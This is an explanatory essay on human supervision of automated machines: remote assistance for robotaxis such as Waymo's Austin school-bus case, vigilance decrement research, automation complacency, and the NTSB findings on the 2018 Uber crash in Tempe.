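Even someone who knows both the machine and the place needs time to learn what is happening now. Bainbridge calls the knowledge operators build up during a shift "working storage", and distinguishes it from the short-term memory that holds a telephone number. Operators remember the results of their predictions and decisions about the process, including what they will have to do later, rather than the raw readings. For example, an operator may forget that a tank is at 71 degrees but know that it will need cooling in ten minutes and that it is best to start early because the valve is slow.

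This is why some operators came in early for their shift. They presumably knew the plant well, and on most days nothing was wrong with it, but they still needed that time before they took control. When something is wrong, a supervisor responding to an alarm has to take control without that time.

Lasting knowledge of a process is hard to acquire. Bainbridge argues that it develops only through use and feedback on whether the operator's actions worked. People who learn about a process in a classroom, without practical exercises, will probably not understand or remember much of it. Operators also need to know how the process should behave at each stage. In a batch process, a temperature of 80 degrees may be right after 40 minutes but alarming after ten. Written procedures help, but they cannot cover every possibility, so operators have to work out the rest themselves.

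Remote assistants for robotaxis usually start without knowing what has been happening around the car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's agents do not monitor vehicles continuously and respond only when a car sends a request. An agent who joins then may see a bus stopped at the roadside. A driver who has followed the bus for three streets knows that it has been picking up children, and a driver who takes that route every morning expects those stops.

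There is some experimental evidence that people respond more slowly when they haven't been watching. *Real-Time Sensory Information for Remote Supervision of Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, by Mann, Edet and colleagues, reviews studies from the University of Manitoba. In one of them, participants supervised a simulated sprayer and clicked a button when they perceived an alert. They responded faster when they watched the sprayer continuously than when they were also playing a game on a second screen. The click recorded only that they had perceived the alert, and the experiment did not measure how much longer they would have needed to work out what was wrong.

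### What distance takes away

A remote supervisor sees only what the cameras show, whereas a tractor driver can hear the pump change pitch, feel a wheel sink into soft ground, smell hot oil and notice movement at the edge of the field. Mann and colleagues cite research in which operators of seeding machines regularly looked at seven areas, including the view ahead, the planter, its edge and the displays in the cab.

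"Ship sense" is a navigator's feel for how a vessel is responding to its rudder and engines and to the wind, waves and depth of water. Much of it comes through the body. The deck leans in a turn, the hull may vibrate more in shallow water, and an officer can feel the bow slamming into the waves and slow down before anything breaks. Someone who controls the ship from a desk on shore sees its speed and heading as numbers but can't feel it move.

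Engineers could restore part of this with microphones, vibration sensors or a moving chair. But ship sense also depends on experience, because the officer has to know how much slamming is normal for this ship in this sea. Local custom is even harder to transmit. Sensors don't show that the ferry captains in a certain strait expect other ships to give way, or that a farmer moves cows across the lane at four o'clock.

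The value of sound seems to depend on the task. Mann and colleagues cite a study of a simulated farm vehicle in which sounds helped people monitor the machine but did not help them steer, perhaps because steering is a purely visual task. Software can also use sound. Researchers recorded a combine harvester near its straw chopper and trained a neural network to distinguish between the engine running alone, the machine threshing, and the machine threshing at 80 per cent of capacity. The network was right about 99 per cent of the time when given longer stretches of sound. But the researchers recorded only one crop under one set of conditions, and recognising a normal operating mode is easier than recognising a fault nobody has recorded. Still, such software might give a useful warning to a supervisor who cannot hear the machine.

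The supervisor's location affects how much of this they lose. Edet and Mann distinguished four places from which to supervise a farm machine: another vehicle in the same field, the edge of the field, the farm office and somewhere off the farm. A comparison of the four favoured the edge of the field for large grain farms. A farmer there can do other jobs nearby and still reach the machine quickly, and can also feel the wind. Mann and colleagues suggest that an agency might supervise machines from off the farm for a fee, though they doubt that many farmers would accept this. Like the contractor, the agency's staff would have plenty of experience of the machine and little or none of the farm.

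### What the sprayer studies measured

People who know the work ask for different information from people who design the machine. When the Manitoba researchers surveyed the farming community about what a remote supervisor of a sprayer should see, at least 75 per cent of respondents recommended wind speed and wind direction. They also recommended boom height, nozzle status and warnings about obstacles. The researchers then consulted expert designers, and the items that Mann and colleagues list as essential for most of them include fuel level, tyre pressure, battery status and spray pressure, but not wind. The list may be incomplete, so it doesn't show that the designers forgot about drift, but it suggests how a company could end up selling a sprayer that doesn't show its supervisor changes in the wind.

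In another study, 29 people with at least two years' experience operating sprayers watched ten video clips from cameras at different positions on a working machine. They described what they saw and what they learned from it, and rated its importance. They preferred views of the boom and nozzles, the field ahead, and the sprayer from above. They noticed spray drift, wet spots, poor patches of crop, obstacles and the approaching end of the field in these views. They found little relevant information in five of the ten clips.

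The operators tended to describe whatever was most prominent in the frame, so designers influence what a supervisor notices by choosing where to point the camera. A camera with a perfect view of the nozzles will draw attention to the nozzles, even if the danger is behind a hedge. Bainbridge gave a similar warning about displays, citing work that found a display ideal for normal conditions can hide abnormal ones as they develop.

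This study had no inexperienced group, so it cannot show how much the operators' experience helped them. Nunoo (2025), in *Assessment of Interface for Remote Supervision of Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, tested 20 people aged 18 to 35 with no farming experience. After five minutes of instruction, each supervised a simulated sprayer in two trials of about ten minutes. In both trials, they had a view of the field ahead and coloured indicators for things such as tank levels, flow rates, boom height and nozzles. In one trial, they also had video of the left and right booms. Each trial contained eight malfunctions, and participants had to click when they noticed one and then identify it from a list.

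| Measure | Indicators only | Indicators and boom video |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunctions correctly identified | 126 of 160 (79%) | 150 of 160 (94%) |
| Average response time | 2.9 seconds | 3.0 seconds |
| Usability rating out of 100 | 64 | 80 |

The video cut errors from 34 to 10 and made no significant difference to speed. The statistical test for accuracy treated all 320 answers as independent, although they came from only 20 people, so the result is less certain than it looks. Nunoo also filmed the sprayer on a university lawn and staged the faults. All the participants preferred the version with video, but three-quarters said they would rather call it up when they needed it than have it on all the time.

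Video was less useful in an earlier Manitoba experiment. Participants looked at it only about 30 per cent of the time, and it gave them a sense of security but did not typically help them detect malfunctions. Nunoo's video may have been more useful because the cameras were at the height of the nozzles, where a blockage is easy to see.

In Nunoo's experiment, complete beginners identified 94 per cent of the faults after five minutes of instruction, which suggests that not every supervisor must know the place well. But all the faults were in the machine and on a list. A red indicator for an empty tank means the same thing in Manitoba as in Kent. The experiment did not test a case like the pond, where the machine works perfectly and the trouble is in its surroundings.

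*The influence of camera placement on the situation awareness* (Folorunsho, 2021) came closer to testing experience. It compared three camera heights and three angles, and only some of the participants had operated farm machines. Participants chose between pairs of videos and rated how hard it was to detect and interpret frisbees placed on the ground. They preferred the view from a camera 1.5 metres up, tilted 30 degrees below the horizontal. According to Mann and colleagues, students and experienced operators both ranked the 30-degree views highest. This is useful for mounting a camera, but it doesn't show that experience is unimportant, because frisbees have no usual place in a field and knowledge of farming gives no advantage in interpreting them. The participants also rated difficulty without having to decide what the machine should do.

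### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

A case from Austin, Texas, shows how hard it is to tell whether a remote person's mistake comes from not knowing the place. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents and makes non-binding recommendations, gives a preliminary account of the case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

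At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a westbound school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals and to remain stopped. The street has two through lanes in each direction and a left-turn lane, with no divider. It was daylight, with clear weather and a dry road.

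A Waymo car with nobody in it, coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent its remote assistance service the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle went by in the lane to the car's right before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

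The agent was in the loop in this exchange, so they did not have to notice the trouble unprompted and could have prevented the violation by answering "Yes". The car was standing still in a reasonably safe place, so a slower answer would have done little harm. Most of the usual obstacles to a successful intervention were absent, and the agent still gave the wrong answer. The car was right to stop, and it would have broken no law by waiting for the bus to leave.

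Federal investigators have since looked at more incidents of this kind but have not determined what went wrong in this one. The NTSB added another Austin incident, from 25 March, to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars over a defect that could make them pass a school bus after first slowing or stopping. It said that it had finished updating their software in November. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a query into 2,895 cars in November 2026 to find out whether the fix had worked, because most of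 the incidents it had identified happened after the update. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's response that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. The repeated incidents suggest that the software itself had trouble with school buses, although the query is not a finding that the fix failed. It is unclear how many of the incidents involved an agent's answer.

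### Did the agent need to know Austin?

Distance probably didn't keep the agent from understanding the Texas street. The agent was in the United States, where yellow school buses with flashing lights are familiar, and didn't need to know Texas law to answer the question. The agent only had to say whether this was a school bus and whether its signals were on, and the car was left to apply the rule.

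Five vehicles besides the Waymo car also passed the bus, although their drivers could presumably see the whole street and weren't relying on video. Some of them probably drove there every day. Videos of other incidents also show human drivers passing buses alongside automated cars, according to Education Week (2026). Familiarity with a place doesn't guarantee that people will follow its rules. A driver who is late for work may ignore a stop arm that they have seen and understood, whereas the agent had no such reason to hurry.

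The other drivers may even have misled the agent. People on an unfamiliar street often judge what is allowed by watching what everyone else does. Four vehicles had gone by before the answer arrived, and if the agent's view included them, they would have suggested that the bus was not signalling.

None of this makes the car's record acceptable. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars had passed school buses illegally at perhaps ten times the rate of human drivers, which is a reason not to excuse the car merely because five other vehicles also passed the bus.

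Remote help works in some emergencies. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The NTSB reports that an agent, also in Novi, called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came. The agent had to recognise a collision and find a safe place to stop nearby, which someone in Michigan could do without knowing Santa Monica.

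In another Austin case, the person at the scene was more useful. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car attempting a U-turn near a mass shooting stopped sideways across the road and blocked an ambulance. A police officer scanned a code on the car to contact Waymo, got in and drove it into a nearby parking garage, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). The episode lasted less than three minutes, and the ambulance took another route. The officer could see what the emergency was, where the ambulance needed to go and where there was space for the car. But the officer could also drive the car, which Waymo's remote agents cannot do, so it is unclear how much local knowledge helped.

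### Licences and the agents in the Philippines

A political dispute over who is qualified to advise a driverless car began in February 2026, when a Waymo executive told a US Senate committee that some of the company's remote agents worked in the Philippines. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to seven companies about their remote staff, and his office published the results in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

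Markey's office found that Waymo was the only one of the seven companies to use overseas agents, who make up half of its remote assistance workforce. Waymo requires them to hold a local driving licence, but not a US one. Among the other companies, only Motional had remote staff without a US licence, a few people who could not get one because of a physical disability. The office argues that a foreign licence is no substitute, because road rules will almost certainly differ, and that anyone who influences how a car behaves on US roads should generally have passed a US test. It also objects to the longer signal delays and weaker legal protection for data abroad.

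Waymo had said in *Advice, not control* that its agents answer specific requests and do not drive the cars. The car's software can use or reject their advice. All agents must have a driving licence, and the company checks their driving history and criminal record and tests them for drugs, colour blindness and spatial recognition. A separate team, based entirely in the United States, handles more complex work, such as dealing with the emergency services and the aftermath of collisions.

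The distinction between advice and control matters legally. Restricting agents to advice also limits the harm a bad agent can do, because the agent cannot steer the car. But the Austin car was stationary until the agent answered, and then it drove past the bus, so for that decision the agent's advice had much the same effect as control.

The software also has limited ability to reject bad advice. All seven companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous guidance, but the office cites the Austin case as a reason for doubt. A car can reject advice that conflicts with something it has detected, such as an instruction to drive through a pedestrian. It is much less able to reject a wrong answer when it requested help because it couldn't reliably tell, for example, whether the signals were on.

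Markey's office makes a weaker case about licences. It asks whether the agent in the Austin case held a US licence but does not answer. Its own findings suggest that the agent probably did, since it says the staff without US licences are the ones abroad. A US licence is also poor evidence of local knowledge. Ohio, for example, doesn't require drivers to stop for a school bus coming the other way on a road with four or more lanes, so an experienced driver from Ohio could easily misjudge whether to stop for one on East Oltorf Street. Someone in Manila who has spent a year answering questions about Austin's streets may know them better than someone who started work in Michigan last week.

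How much agents learn from their work depends on whether they find out if their answers were right. If Bainbridge is correct that lasting knowledge needs feedback, an agent who answers "No" and moves on to the next request has learned nothing about school buses, while one who later sees a recording of the car driving past the stop arms probably has learned something. A licence requirement would be easy to enforce, but regular feedback and a test on the cities an agent serves would come closer to ensuring what Markey's office wants.

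### How to find out why a supervisor was wrong

The agent may have answered "No" because they lacked the relevant local knowledge, had a poor view, misread the question or answered too quickly, or for some other reason. The wording is a plausible cause because it combines two questions. An agent who thought the vehicle was an ordinary bus would answer "No", and so would one who recognised a school bus but saw no flashing lights.

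The records of a single case could rule out some of these explanations. Investigators would need the exact images the agent saw, when the car recorded them, the delay before the answer and details of the agent's training. Researchers could learn more by showing recordings of many similar incidents to local drivers and to people who have never been to the city. They could vary the picture quality, the wording and the time allowed.

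| Explanation | Evidence from the case | Evidence from an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of familiarity | The lights and arms were clear in the images, but the agent did not know what they meant | Local drivers do better than strangers even with a clear view, a simple question and plenty of time |
| Poor view | The lights or arms were blurred, hidden or missing from the images | Both groups make fewer errors with better pictures |
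| Bad question | The agent meant "No" to only one part of it | Errors fall when people answer two separate questions |
| Haste | The answer came almost at once, or other requests were waiting | Errors fall when people have more time |

The explanations may also overlap, because someone who knows what to expect can make sense of a worse picture. Suppose local drivers are wrong 2 per cent of the time with a clear view and 6 per cent with a blurred one, while strangers are wrong 3 per cent and 25 per cent of the time. Familiarity would then prevent about three-quarters of the errors strangers make with a blurred view, but would make little difference with a clear one. A company with these results could reduce errors by training its agents in local conditions or fitting better cameras.

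The Manitoba studies did not include this kind of comparison. Nunoo changed the view but tested only beginners, and the study with the ten video clips tested only experienced operators. Nunoo recommends comparing the two groups directly, in real fields and over longer periods.

Robotaxi companies may already have enough data for a first attempt, since they could compare the error rates of agents with different amounts of experience of a city. They would have to compare similar requests, because a team that handles collisions will make more mistakes than one that identifies traffic lights, wherever it works. Outsiders cannot yet make this comparison. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office even how often their remote staff step in.

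## Can people keep watch over a machine that rarely fails?

A supervisor who knows both the machine and the place can still miss a failure by looking away at the wrong moment. If the farmer's sprayer went wrong every five minutes, he or she would need no reminder to watch it. A sprayer that goes wrong twice a year is a much better machine, but watching it achieves nothing for hundreds of hours.

Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied how well people watch for rare signals. More recently, they have studied people who do other work while supervising a machine that does the checking. People often do badly in both situations, for somewhat different reasons, though in some experiments they do very well.

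### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, radar observers in British aircraft searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by watching a screen for small blips. They had extensive training and good reason to try hard, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job. For two hours, volunteers watched a pointer like a clock hand move round a plain white background in regular steps, and had to report whenever it made a double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter of the US National Research Council's book *Workload Transition*, accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and then more slowly.

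Researchers call this fall the vigilance decrement, and they have found it in many other tasks. It usually sets in quickly. Teichner's 1974 review found that the decline ended after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues point out in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) that individuals rarely follow the smooth average curve, so an employer can't use it to predict when a particular supervisor will stop noticing things.

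*The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research by Klein and Feltmate (2025), reports that Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or even eliminate the decrement. Urging people to be especially attentive made no difference, which suggests that companies can't rely on telling supervisors to stay alert.

A supervisor's job can be harder or easier than the clock test. In some of the best-known experiments, volunteers looked for about 30 signals an hour, whereas the supervisor of a good machine may wait months for one. People detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer, so supervisors may do worse than the volunteers did. But laboratory signals are deliberately faint and brief. People detect more of them when they are stronger or last longer, up to about four seconds, and noticing a breakdown that comes with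 a loud noise and a red light takes hardly any vigilance. Spray drifting slowly towards a pond is much more like the faint laboratory signals.

### Failing to see and deciding not to report

Someone who misses a signal may not have perceived it, or may have perceived something and decided it wasn't worth reporting. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that every event gives the observer some amount of evidence, which is greater on average for a signal than for a non-signal, but with some overlap. The observer reports everything above a cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Researchers can estimate it from the proportion of signals that the observer reports (H) and the proportion of non-signals that the observer reports by mistake (F):

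d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

Suppose a contractor watching the sprayer catches 84 per cent of blocked nozzles at the start of the morning but only 50 per cent by eleven o'clock. The drop has two possible explanations, and the contractor's false alarms show which is correct.

| | Blockages caught | False alarms | d′ |
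|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the morning | 84% | 16% | 2 |
| Eleven o'clock, with a stricter cut-off | 50% | 2% | 2 |
| Eleven o'clock, with weaker sensitivity | 50% | 16% | 1 |

Since 1963, researchers have argued about which of these is typical. That year, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that observers became stricter, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that sensitivity fell. In 1995 See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of sensitivity in most of them. But in 2016 Thomson and colleagues pointed out that if people rarely raise false alarms to begin with, their false alarm rate has little room to fall, so a stricter cut-off can look like weaker sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate accept the warning but think it goes too far to reject every finding of lost sensitivity. They also discuss lapses, periods when the observer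 isn't attending at all and so produces neither detections nor false alarms.

A stricter cut-off can be a sensible response to experience. In 1978 Craig analysed 30 published studies and found strong support for the idea that volunteers expect too many signals at first, then gradually adjust until they report about as many as there are. A supervisor who has investigated 40 unusual noises and found nothing wrong will want more evidence before investigating the next. Someone who must be 50 per cent sure of a fault before stopping a chemical process will stop it less often as the process becomes more reliable, and will miss more of the real faults.

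### Boredom or exhaustion?

Explanations for why people watch less well over time fall into two main groups. Overload theories treat watching as hard work that uses up a limited mental resource faster than the watcher can replace it. Several findings support this view. The decline is often steeper when the task is harder, and lack of sleep makes it worse. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* cites an experiment in which accuracy fell more over time when people had to remember locations than when they had to remember other things. People also describe these tasks as effortful, tiring and stressful. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out that early theories based on low arousal could not explain this.

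According to underload theories, watching is so monotonous that the mind drifts. People do report that their minds wander more as a task goes on, and they sometimes perform better when the task is more varied or when they have a second task.

The two families seem to give employers opposite advice about whether to reduce or increase a supervisor's load. A moderate load may be best. One experiment that Hemmerich and colleagues discuss found a marked decline under both low and high mental loads but none under a moderate one, though later studies have not always found the same result.

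Newer theories drop the idea that a mental resource runs out. According to the resource-control theory, people have as much mental capacity after an hour as at the start, but they gradually lose control over how they use it, and more of it goes to daydreaming. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* tested this and found that vigilance and executive control declined together, although the correlation was fairly small. According to the opportunity-cost theory, people constantly and mostly unconsciously compare the value of continuing a task with the value of doing something else. This theory seems to fit the supervision of a reliable machine especially well, because another minute of watching almost never reveals a problem, while a phone nearly always offers something new.

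Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, conclude that overload, underload and opportunity cost all play a part in declining performance. They had 123 people track a target in a driving simulation while responding to some signals and ignoring others. Performance declined at different points on different measures, and how fast the signals arrived also mattered. The sessions lasted only about 12 minutes and participants did both tasks by hand, so the results apply more to divided attention than to a long shift supervising a machine.

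### Who imposed the watch?

The psychologist Peter Hancock thinks research has wrongly blamed watchers for the vigilance decrement. *In Search of Vigilance* (Hancock, 2013) calls the decrement "iatrogenic", a medical term for an illness caused by treatment. In his view, watchers are adjusting reasonably to a badly designed task that others have forced on them, rather than losing a capacity, and the designers should fix it.

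Breaks and feedback can remove the decrement, which supports Hancock. So does a study of people who read mammograms, whose ability to detect signs of cancer did not decline over time. Hemmerich and colleagues link this to the high stakes. But the stakes were also very high for the radar observers over the Bay of Biscay, so high stakes can't be the whole explanation. It may also have helped that a mammogram reader has something definite to examine in every image, whereas a radar observer may have watched an empty sea for hours.

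Hemmerich and colleagues reply that the vigilance decrement also occurs outside the laboratory. Drivers of automated cars get worse at detecting critical events over time, and so do people doing surveillance work. *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* adds air traffic control, nuclear power plants and airport baggage screening. The decline also occurs in jumping spiders, which went from detecting about 57 per cent of targets to about 40 per cent over three four-minute periods in an experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe.

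These examples show that the decrement occurs outside the laboratory, but they are consistent with Hancock's claim about its cause, because employers can impose the same kind of watch on control room staff that psychologists impose on their subjects. A person on the loop is in the position Hancock objects to, because someone else has decided that the machine will do the work and the person will watch. *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a commentary by Sharpe and Tyndall, argues that perfect vigilance is impossible for anyone. That is surely right, but an employer needs to know how far from perfect people are in a particular job.

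### When the machine does the checking

Mackworth's volunteers had to find the signals themselves. Many supervisors have a machine that finds and corrects most problems, so they only need to catch what it misses.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a simple flight simulation over four 30-minute sessions. In the first of two experiments, participants kept a moving marker on target and managed the fuel by hand while also supervising an automated routine that was supposed to detect and correct engine malfunctions. When the routine missed one, they had to notice and deal with it.

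For some participants, the routine handled a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5 per cent or about 56 per cent. For others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Participants caught 33 per cent of the routine's failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 82 per cent when it varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In the second experiment, participants only had to supervise the routine, and they caught nearly all its failures however reliable it was.

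People seem to have stopped checking because the routine's performance was steady, whether it was good or bad. One of the two constant-reliability groups used a routine that missed nearly half of all malfunctions. If the groups were the same size, then even if the group with the better routine had caught nothing, this group could have averaged at most 66 per cent, still well below 82. Changes in reliability may have reminded people to look.

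Strictly, automation complacency means that people detect malfunctions less well when automation handles a task than when they do it themselves. Comparing constant with varying automation doesn't quite show this. Molloy and Parasuraman compared automated and manual conditions in 1996, in an experiment where the automation failed only once in half an hour. Participants doing all three tasks were worse at noticing this failure than at noticing malfunctions when they monitored the engine by hand. More of them noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten.

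Molloy and Parasuraman also tested people who only supervised the engine, and these participants did equally well early and late. But people who did only a simple visual watching task, closer to Mackworth's clock, got worse with time. So neither having nothing else to do nor being busy guarantees that people will keep watching well. The participants whose performance held up best had a single task with enough in it to hold their attention.

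An earlier experiment found no complacency. In 1989 Thackray and Touchstone gave people a simulated air traffic control task, some of them with an automated aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft. The aid failed twice in two hours, but people with it detected the conflicts about as well as people without it. Participants had only this one task, so the result is consistent with the second experiment in the 1993 study. It is still a reason not to assume that anyone who supervises automation will stop paying attention.

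### Pilots, controllers and drivers

Similar problems have appeared in tests of trained operators, not just volunteers at a desk. In 2001 Galster and Parasuraman tested qualified private pilots in a flight simulator, and the pilots noticed fewer engine malfunctions when an automated system monitored the engine than when they monitored it themselves. In 2005 Metzger and Parasuraman tested experienced air traffic controllers with an aid that predicted conflicts. The controllers performed better with the aid while it worked properly, but when it missed a conflict, they were less likely to detect that conflict than when they worked without the aid.

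Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, that simple practice does not overcome it, and that it arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A person with no other duties may therefore supervise a moderately interesting machine well for half an hour, but companies often automate a task so that someone can do other work at the same time.

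De Waard and colleagues (1999) studied drivers in a simulator with an automated highway system, in which the car controlled its own speed and followed other cars closely. When the system failed, a driver who did nothing would end up about ten centimetres behind another car. Only half of the 20 drivers took over. It is unclear how many of the others missed the shrinking gap and how many noticed it but expected the car to brake, in which case they were watching but failed to act.

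### How often should anyone look?

Neville Moray, a human-factors researcher, objected that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. A supervisor with several things to watch can't look at them all at once, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. To show complacency, researchers must work out how often supervisors should look and then show that they look less often than that.

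Suppose a look costs *c*, in lost time or neglected work, and the supervisor looks every *T* hours. Looking then costs *c/T* per hour. Failures arrive at a rate of *λ* per hour, and each does *h* worth of damage for every hour that it goes unnoticed. A failure is equally likely to occur at any point between two looks, so on average it waits *T*/2 hours, and failures cost *λhT*/2 per hour. The total is

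*c/T* + *λhT*/2

Frequent looks make the first part large, and rare looks make the second part large. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, so that −*c/T*² + *λh*/2 = 0, which gives

*T* = √(2*c*/*λh*)

With *c* = 1 and *h* = 200, the best interval grows as follows when the machine improves:

| Failures per hour | Best interval between looks | Average delay before noticing | Total cost per hour |
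|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 2.0 |
| 0.001 | 3.2 hours | 1.6 hours | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 10 hours | 5 hours | 0.2 |

The supervisor of the best machine takes five hours on average to notice a failure. This supervisor is doing what the costs justify, and the total cost is a tenth of what it was with the worst machine. But an investigator who looked only at the failure would probably call the delay negligence.

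*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, by Bagheri and Jamieson, applied a similar cost model to a flight simulation with several tasks. Unlike in the formula above, the best pattern of looking in their model did not change with the automation's reliability, so the answer depends on which costs a model includes. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than they could have, but they became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson argue that complacency should have made them less efficient.

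Moray's point is logically sound, and it is a good reason to record where people look as well as what they miss. But it doesn't explain everything in the 1993 experiment. The less reliable constant routine failed more often on average than the varying one, so a supervisor following the formula would have checked the constant one more often.

The formula also assumes that damage builds up steadily until someone notices. Many failures have a deadline instead. Suppose a failure does a fixed harm *H* unless the supervisor looks within *w* hours of its start. Someone who looks every *T* hours, where *T* is longer than *w*, catches a fraction *w/T* of failures. The cost per hour is then

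*c/T* + *λH*(1 − *w/T*) = *λH* + (*c* − *λHw*)/*T*

The supervisor should look every *w* hours if *λHw* is greater than *c*, because each extra look is then worthwhile, and should not look at all if it is smaller. Looking only occasionally makes sense in neither case.

For example, suppose the person in the driver's seat of an automated car has four seconds to notice an emergency, an unnoticed emergency does £5 million of harm, and a glance at the road costs a penny. Glancing every four seconds costs £9 an hour. If there is one emergency every 10,000 hours, each glance prevents 56 pence of harm on average, so the person should watch constantly unless emergencies are rarer than about one in 550,000 hours. Moray's argument can therefore justify seldom checking a slow process, but it does little to justify seldom looking at the road.

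These calculations also count the harm to everyone. A supervisor who bears all the boredom and only a small part of the harm has much less reason to keep looking. Nobody can calculate an interval without knowing the failure rate, which is hard to estimate for a machine that rarely fails.

### Is complacency an explanation?

Other critics think the concept of complacency is unscientific. In 2004 Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel called it a "folk model". They argued that it swaps one label for another without breaking the problem down into anything researchers can measure, that no evidence could prove it wrong, and that people apply it far too widely. The reasoning can easily become circular, because people may blame a missed fault on complacency when their only evidence of complacency is the missed fault.

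In a 2008 reply to Dekker and his colleagues, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens argued that situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation are useful concepts. They said these concepts can be measured separately from performance, are supported by a large body of evidence, and help to predict when people will do well or badly.

Parasuraman and his colleagues have the stronger argument about experiments. If complacency means that people catch fewer malfunctions with automation than without it, an experiment can test for it and find none, as Thackray and Touchstone's did. But a difference between two groups doesn't show what was going on in a particular operator's mind before an accident. Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism is much stronger in accident investigations, because an investigator usually has no second group for comparison.

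### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental software was driving the car, a Volvo, while an operator sat in the driver's seat to monitor it and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the car and the operator did.

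The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and each time it treated her as a new object with no history of movement. It also could not represent a pedestrian crossing the road outside a crosswalk. At 1.2 seconds before the impact, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such cases, partly to avoid braking for false alarms and partly to let the operator take over. After that second, it could no longer prevent the crash without exceeding its braking limits, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe.

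The operator had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console, and her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down in that direction, including 26.5 seconds without a break on an earlier pass along the same stretch of road. At 45 miles per hour, a car covers more than 500 metres in that time. Before the crash she looked down for about five seconds, looked up about one second before the impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

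The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond in time to prevent the crash. The street lighting was adequate and nothing blocked the view. The operator also had knowledge that remote supervisors often lack, having completed a three-week training course and travelled this route 73 times with the car driving itself. Her familiarity with the route didn't help while she wasn't watching the road, and it may have made watching seem unnecessary.

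Even if none of those 73 trips had needed an emergency intervention, she could have learned little about the risk from them. A car that needs one every 25 trips, on average, has about a one in twenty chance of completing 73 trips without any. Her experience would therefore have been compatible with that rate, which is far too high for an operator to watch television safely. To estimate the true rate, she would have needed records from the whole fleet, which had driven the route about 50,000 times. Other Uber operators told investigators that they occasionally met pedestrians crossing in the middle of the road.

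The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. That claim is too broad, because people did well in the experiments where they had only one system to supervise.

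The vigilance decrement does not explain the crash very well either. The show was already playing when the trip began, so the operator did not start out watching carefully and then slowly tire. Her behaviour fits the opportunity-cost account better, since she had something more interesting to do and had probably learned to expect nothing to happen on the road. It also resembles the experiments in which a second task drew attention away from the automation, except that the operator in Tempe chose the second task herself. Footage of her driving by hand would help to show whether the automation made the difference. If she watched her phone just as much then, it would be wrong to call her behaviour "complacency".

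Marc Green, who has written a series of articles on the crash, makes a criticism much like Dekker and Hollnagel's. He thinks investigators like the term "automation complacency" because it places the fault inside a person's head. In *Death By Uber 4*, he agrees with the NTSB that so many routine trips would inevitably reduce an operator's vigilance, but finds it inexplicable that the agency then named the operator as the probable cause and Uber as only a contributor.

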